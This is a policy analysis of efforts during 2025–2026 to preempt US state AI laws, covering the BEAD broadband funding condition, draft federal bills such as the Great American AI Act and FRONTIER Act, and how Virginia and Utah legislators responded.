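The BEAD condition seems legally vulnerable because the link between chatbot laws and rural broadband is weak. The order requires the Commerce Department to explain how a patchwork of AI laws "threatens to undermine BEAD-funded deployments", apparently to help show that the condition relates to the program's purpose. States could also point out that the Senate considered tying AI laws to broadband money in 2025 and removed the provision.

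As of early December 2026, it is unclear whether the Commerce Department has applied the AI condition to any state, which it could not do without a published list. A similar dispute shows how the pressure can work. According to *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections* (Dayen, 2026), the terms of California's $1.42 billion BEAD grant bar the state from enforcing its internet regulations for 14 years. California took the money but said it would stand behind its net neutrality laws (Johnson, 2026, *California accepts big broadband money from Trump*). The state's letter about the terms did not sway the federal agency that runs BEAD (Neenan, 2026, *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions*).

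California can afford to have that argument in court, but a small state that depends on the grant to connect its rural counties might prefer to repeal a law or never pass it.

### Federal rules in exchange for state ones

The White House published its proposal for Congress, the National AI Legislative Framework, in March 2026. Under the outline set by the December order, Congress would preempt state laws that conflict with a minimally burdensome national policy, but not those on child safety, data centers or state government's own use of AI. The framework has no legal force, and Congress hasn't enacted it.

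On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Four other House members, two from each party, backed the 269-page text, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the draft would replace the state laws it overrides with federal duties.

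Representative Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* describes a draft bill that would require frontier model developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They would have to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives were at risk, and hire a federally licensed auditor to check whether the plan was adequate and whether the company followed it. Fines could reach $1 million a day. State attorneys general could request the incident reports and audits, and could seek injunctions.

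In return, the draft would preempt any state or local law "specifically targeting the development of AI models" for three years. It would spare laws on the use or deployment of AI, general laws and the right to sue under common law. On that wording, state rules would probably divide as follows:

| State rule | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Safety frameworks for frontier models in California, New York and Illinois | Displaced by similar federal duties |
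| Disclosure of training data under California's AB 2013 | Displaced |
| Limits on training models with minors' chats, as in the People-First Chatbot Bill | Probably displaced |
| Documentation that Colorado makes developers give to their customers | Open to dispute |
| Crisis protocols and reminders in companion chatbots | Spared |
| A family's negligence suit over a teenager's death | Spared |

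The line between development and use is sensible, but companies would dispute where it falls. Connecticut could argue that its ban on offering certain companion chatbots to minors regulates use, because it limits whom a company may serve. A company could reply that it can only comply by training a different model, so the ban regulates development. Courts might take much of the three years to decide who is right.

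Congress has not passed the draft, which pleased few people outside its group of sponsors. A safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Axios reported that the White House was skeptical of strict requirements on companies. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes opposition from industry, civil society and labor, and names AB 2013 among the laws the draft would displace.

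In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web described it in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Evaluators would need no license, unlike the auditors in the Obernolte–Trahan draft, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. It would also override some state laws, but Anthropic conceded that this part was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Until it does, state legislators can't tell which of their laws would survive. This is a serious defect because a company that dislikes a state law can use the uncertainty to fight it in court.

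### What the November elections changed

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. Republicans will then no longer have the majorities they need to pass a moratorium on state AI laws through a budget bill without Democratic votes, the approach that preemption's supporters tried first. Democrats will also choose which AI bills get hearings.

The elections didn't give Democrats the power to protect state laws by statute, because Trump can veto a bill and Congress would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him. The Justice Department can also keep suing, and the Commerce Department can still publish its list.

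Any federal standard now has to satisfy both a Democratic Congress and Trump. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterms but thinks the elections could lead to a federal standard. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), Transformer judged strong AI legislation much more likely than before, though it would still need Trump's signature. The obvious bargain is to preempt state laws in exchange for real duties on companies, as Obernolte and Trahan proposed. But Democrats now have less reason to accept a weak version, and the White House, which found the June draft too strict, may prefer no law to a stronger one.

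### The case for one national rule

Supporters of a national rule want different things. The Trump administration wants fewer burdens on companies and says that differing state laws are hardest on start-ups, as the start-up group Engine also argues. Obernolte and Trahan want uniform protection. In an op-ed quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), they wrote that "Risks created by AI don't stop at state lines", because companies build the most advanced systems in one state and people use them in all fifty.

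The case for overriding state laws is strongest for rules on training large models. A company can show Californian teenagers a different crisis message from Texan ones, but it is unlikely to train a separate frontier model for each state. The strictest state's training rules therefore tend to apply to everyone, including people who can't vote for that state's legislators. Arguably, a legislature elected by the whole country should make rules that have national effects.

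Expertise is another good reason. Fifty states can't each hire people who know how to test a frontier model, and it would be wasteful if they did. Colorado didn't fund even one full-time lawyer to write its rules on automated decisions. The June draft would authorize $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that evaluates AI systems, and let it pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale. But Congress may not provide the money it authorizes, and a national center would do little for a state that needs someone to enforce a chatbot law.

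### The case for state authority

The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal move toward preempting state AI laws since December 2025 and argues that no president or agency can erase them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC's legal claim is largely right about presidents but somewhat less so about agencies, which can preempt state laws if Congress has given them the power.

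The June draft is the best evidence for the states. Its revenue threshold and normal deadline for reporting incidents match those in California's SB 53, and Illinois, like the draft, requires outside audits. If the 2025 moratorium had passed, states would have had little reason to write these laws, and Congress would have had fewer provisions to borrow. The overlap doesn't prove the provisions work. SB 53 had been in force for only five months when the draft appeared, and Illinois's audits don't start until 2028. If Congress passed the draft in 2027, federal auditing would replace the Illinois version before it produced any reports.

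States can also act sooner, and Congress still hasn't passed a general law on companion chatbots. Preempting the states' laws without a federal replacement would leave families to rely on ordinary lawsuits, which usually come after someone has been hurt. Chatbot laws also draw on powers that states have always used, such as protecting consumers and licensing therapists. The best argument for a national rule mostly doesn't apply to chatbot laws, because a company can change a chatbot's reminders or crisis messages by state without training a new model.

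Supporters of uniform rules are still right to complain that definitions differ, but Congress could fix that without deciding how strict the rules should be. It could define "companion chatbot" for all states, require a basic crisis protocol everywhere, and let states add their own duties.

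## How the threat of federal override changes what states study and pass

Congress has not overridden any state AI law, but the threats of an override and of losing broadband money have already influenced state legislatures. Some have postponed bills, chosen safer subjects or given in to the White House, while others have carried on much as before.

### Virginia's broadband money

Kira Allmann, chief analyst at JCOTS, told Hendrix that the threat to Virginia's BEAD money had a "dramatic chilling effect" and that probably all of the state's AI bills in the 2026 session had died or been tabled. Delegate Cliff Hayes, who chairs both JCOTS and the House technology committee, repeatedly cited the money as a reason to wait, but his figures varied. He spoke of $300 million in February, according to WMRA's *Trump order looms as Virginia legislators consider regulation of artificial intelligence*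 (2026). Days later he told a hearing that "over $800 million" was at risk, as Cardinal News' *AI bills faced a logjam in the General Assembly* (2026) reports. By May the figure was $1.48 billion, according to WMRA's *Trump EO impacts new artificial intelligence laws in Virginia* (2026).

The largest figure is Virginia's whole BEAD allocation. *BEAD Final Proposal Virginia Overview* (2026), from NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that runs the program, puts the allocation at $1,481,489,573 and the cost of building networks at $545,170,411. The December order makes only the remaining $936,319,162 conditional on Virginia's AI laws. NTIA approved the construction plan three weeks before Trump signed the order, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Sen. Warner Applauds Virginia Broadband Approval* (2025). State officials hoped to use some of the remainder to fill gaps in cellular coverage.

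Hayes's caution is understandable even if the threat was unlikely to succeed. A 5% chance of losing $936 million is an expected loss of about $47 million, while postponing a chatbot bill for a year costs the state budget nothing, though it leaves the people the bill would have protected without that protection in the meantime. Some Missouri lawmakers also hesitated over an AI bill because of $900 million in BEAD money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Missouri Lawmakers Fear AI Bill Could Jeopardize Non-Deployment Funds* (2026), and The Center Square reports a similar warning in Louisiana over roughly $800 million.

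Hayes and the governor's office were probably more cautious because the Commerce Department had not published its list of "onerous" laws. Without a list to compare bills against, they had to guess, and their review flagged even Hayes's own bill against bots that buy up concert tickets, which he withdrew. Lawfare argues that the BEAD statute doesn't clearly let the agency make the money depend on AI policy. Just after Hayes's committee postponed Senator Saddam Salim's bill on health insurers' use of AI, Salim told VPM News that the concerns were "real", but he later called the order a "smoke screen" and said the state could have sued.

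Allmann's "probably all" is too strong. Virginia legislators ordered guidance on AI in schools, created an AI safety advisory board under the state's IT agency and commissioned a study of AI policies at the state's colleges. They also voted 96–0 and 40–0 to expand the state's work on AI fraud, according to Cardinal News' *From artificial intelligence to zoos* (2026). Hayes turned his plan for certifying trustworthy AI providers into a study. None of these measures seems to impose a duty on an AI company. Delegate Sam Rasoul, who wrote one of the bills on AI in schools, wanted a stronger mandate but told WMRA that the goal was "not to encroach on the EO".

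Fear of losing federal money doesn't explain every failure either. Bills to make police disclose their AI tools and to report how AI affects state employees also failed, even though the order's proposal for Congress would let states regulate their own governments' use of AI. Hayes also thought many of the session's bills were premature. Virginia's Senate faced the same threat as the House but passed SB 796, a chatbot bill. One of its supporters, Republican senator Bill Stanley, said he wasn't worried about the money. The threat seems to have worked largely because the Democratic chair of one House committee took it seriously.

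Other states took the risk that Virginia avoided. Brennen counts at least six new laws in 2026 that restrict health insurers' use of AI, in states including Republican Iowa and Democratic Washington. By autumn, Virginia's restraint hadn't brought it the leftover money, and states with and without new AI laws were waiting for the same federal guidance. Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026) reports that in September NTIA opened a new round of construction grants from the roughly $21 billion left nationally, but put off the rules for other uses. Senators from both parties were still pressing for those rules at the end of the month, according to *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026).

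### The turn to child safety

Delegate Michelle Lopes Maldonado tried to write a chatbot bill that the White House would tolerate. She told the subcommittee in February that she had written her substitute for HB 635 to fit the order's exemptions, according to Citizen Portal's AI-written account of the hearing. She had told VPM News before the hearing that the bill was probably safe because it dealt with children, but the committee postponed it.

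The timing fits JCOTS's view that the exemption led several states to concentrate on minors in 2026. Brennen counts two states that passed companion chatbot laws in 2025, both under Democratic control, and 14 that passed them or similar laws in the first half of 2026, most under Republican control. A Republican legislator could support a chatbot bill for children without openly defying Trump.

But states' interest in chatbots began before the order. California, Maine, New Hampshire, New York and Utah had all passed chatbot laws in 2025, according to Botero and Zweifel-Keegan's *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session*. Early in the 2026 sessions, they counted more than 60 chatbot bills in 30 states. The legislators who wrote those bills had already seen reports of teenagers' deaths and lawsuits against OpenAI and Character.AI. Brennen also thinks child safety would have attracted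 significant attention without the order.

Data centers are a rough comparison, because the order's proposal for Congress exempts them too. States passed 28 laws on data centers by July 1, 2026, compared with 27 by the same date in 2025. The newer laws were more restrictive, but the similar totals suggest that an exemption alone doesn't produce a surge in laws. States also kept legislating on subjects without an exemption, such as insurers' use of AI and prices set by algorithms. Public alarm therefore probably explains most of the growth in chatbot laws.

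The order may have had more effect on whom the bills protect. A legislator who wants to stay within the exemption has a reason to limit a crisis protocol to minors, though adults have also died after long conversations with chatbots. The same pressure can narrow what a legislature studies. In May Hayes promised rules for 2027 focused on young people, a narrower aim than Allmann's later report had. Hayes might have chosen that focus anyway, since protecting children is popular. Researchers could test the order's influence by comparing the share of chatbot bills limited to minors before and after December 2025, but nobody seems to have published that comparison.

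### A one-sentence memo to Utah

In Utah, the White House intervened against a particular bill. Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican who once worked in sales at Google, introduced HB 286, the AI Transparency Act, in January 2026. It covered companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with the heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the main provisions would have required large developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents to Utah's AI office within 15 days. If they ran a chatbot with a million monthly users that minors could foreseeably reach, they would also have needed a child protection plan. Whistleblowers could have sued over retaliation.

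A Utah House committee approved the bill 8–0 on January 27, with two members absent (Utah House of Representatives, 2026). On February 12, the White House sent the state Senate's majority leader a memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs, 2026). In it, officials said they were "categorically opposed" to the bill and called it "unfixable" because it went against the administration's AI agenda. Their argument was one sentence long, and they gave no legal reason and didn't identify a clause they disliked.

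Accounts of what happened next conflict. Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill died in the Senate, but the Better Utah Institute's bill history shows that it never left the House. Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) reports that the House majority leader, Casey Snider, moved to "circle" the bill, or put it on hold, days after the memo. PRIA's *Utah H.B. 286* dates the hold to February 5, a week before the memo. The House never took a final vote, and on March 6 it filed the bill with those that had not passed.

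If PRIA's date is right, the memo can't have caused the hold, but earlier pressure could have. Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for* reports that White House officials had spoken to Fiefia several times in the preceding weeks and told him no changes would make the bill acceptable. The memo then gave House leaders another reason not to bring the bill back.

More expertise would have done little to help Fiefia. Expertise can help a legislator recognize and narrow a definition that is too broad, but it can't show how to amend a bill to meet an unexplained objection. Senator Michael McKell, the bill's Senate sponsor, said the White House had raised national security concerns but didn't explain them when asked, according to KUER (2026). House Speaker Mike Schultz said that he understood the administration's concerns and that legislators would keep studying the bill.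 Even if they study it until 2027, they may not find out what would satisfy the White House.

HB 286 failed despite its child protection plan, and Maldonado cited the Utah case as a warning for Virginia. But HB 286, Fiefia's bill, also regulated catastrophic risks from frontier models, which Maldonado's bill did not. Other Utah bills on chatbots and deepfakes advanced during the same session, according to News From The States' *White House blocks Utah AI bill*. The White House may therefore have objected mainly to the frontier rules, which would make the Utah memo a weaker warning for Virginia than it seemed.

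Fiefia's career and Utah's interest in the subject both survived the pressure. In June he beat a sitting senator in the Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote, and he won the seat in November, though one race can't show how much voters cared about AI. In September, Governor Spencer Cox called on Congress to require safety reports and protect whistleblowers (Gehrke, 2026, *As Trump bashes AI guardrails, Utah governor calls for whistleblower protection*), both of which HB 286 would have done. The bill would also have had Utah's AI office publish yearly reports and recommendations on frontier models, so legislators lost a source of information along with the rules.

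### States that kept legislating, and their case in Congress

Most states didn't stop legislating on AI. According to Brennen's midyear counts, the number of new AI laws fell modestly from 2025 to 2026, while the number of states passing them fell more. This is consistent with the threat of federal override deterring some legislatures but not others, though a one-year change could have many other causes.

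If broadband money were decisive, states with more of it should have been more cautious. The 29 states with new AI laws had an average of $742.2 million in BEAD funding, compared with $920.9 million for the other 21. But California accounts for much of the gap, and counting it among the states with new laws changes the averages to about $780 million and $874 million. (Brennen's article swaps those two figures, as the arithmetic shows.) The averages also seem to include each state's whole allocation, though only the leftover money is under threat. A better test would compare the leftover amounts and count only laws that impose duties on companies.

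State legislators have also lobbied Congress. In November 2025, more than 290 signed a letter against putting preemption in the defense bill (MacKenzie, *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA*). In June 2026, 203 legislators from 42 states, including Fiefia, opposed the three-year preemption in the draft Great American AI Act in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The signers came from both parties, but even the longer list includes fewer than 4% of the country's state legislators.

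NCSL gives legislatures a more permanent presence in Washington. Its senior legislative director, Barrie Tabin, told North Dakota's interim committee that withholding unrelated grants over AI laws would cause "an uproar across the country", according to the North Dakota Monitor. Tabin said $250 billion in discretionary grants might be at stake, far more than the leftover broadband money. Janne Myrdal, a Republican senator on the committee, called the threat an "overreach". Committees that hear from NCSL can at least learn whether anyone has carried out a threat before they drop a bill because of it.

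Congress has moved some way toward the states' position. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who wrote the June draft, later introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). It would leave alone state laws that protect minors or regulate businesses and people who use AI. On November 19, Trahan proposed going further and letting states keep laws that are more protective than the federal law. The legislators' letters may have helped, but it probably mattered more that Trahan's party, the Democrats, had just won control of the House.

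### What preemption would do to state expertise

So far the threat of federal override has led to a good deal of study, including JCOTS's work on the bills that Virginia postponed. But legislators ordered this work because they hoped to pass legislation in 2027. If Congress prevented that, JCOTS's two staff members would have good reason to move on to subjects on which their legislature could still act.

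The effect on what states study would depend on what Congress preempted. Under the 2025 moratorium, most work on chatbot laws would have lost its purpose. Under the FRONTIER Act, states could still regulate chatbots for minors, and they would still need people who understand AI to buy it for their own agencies and enforce general consumer law. But they would have much less reason to learn about frontier models. For example, JCOTS's study of whether independent organizations can verify the safety of AI products could become less useful, because Virginia might not be able to make a developer hire an auditor, though it could perhaps still certify companies that volunteer.

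Supporters of preemption can argue that fifty legislatures don't all need to study frontier models. In R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026), a group of organizations asks only for a limited period of preemption while Congress develops a lasting national framework. This would save some duplicated effort, but legislatures would struggle to keep their expertise during the pause. About a fifth of state legislative seats were set to change hands in 2026, and a three-year freeze would span at least one more general election in most states. Many of the legislators who took up the subject afterward would have to start again. State legislators made a related objection in their November 2025 letter, that a freeze would "stifle needed innovation in policy design".

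Federal law would keep some of what states have written. The FRONTIER Act uses the same computing threshold as Fiefia's bill and addresses many of the same issues. But copying a threshold doesn't show Congress whether it applies to the right companies, and a state that has never enforced its law can't provide that evidence.

Federal lawmakers can also act before relevant state research is available. At the end of April 2026, the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act, which would ban companies from offering AI companions to minors. JCOTS's report, which argues against relying on the companion label, didn't come out until August. The House or the full Senate could still use the report if someone in Virginia sent it to them.

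Trahan's approach would leave states more able to learn, because they could go beyond the federal rules and compare the results. Someone would still have to decide which laws are more protective. Under New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, for example, officials learn of an incident sooner than under California's usual 15-day deadline, but the company may not yet know what went wrong. If Congress let both deadlines stand and collected the reports, it could find out which deadline produced more useful reports before choosing one for the whole country.
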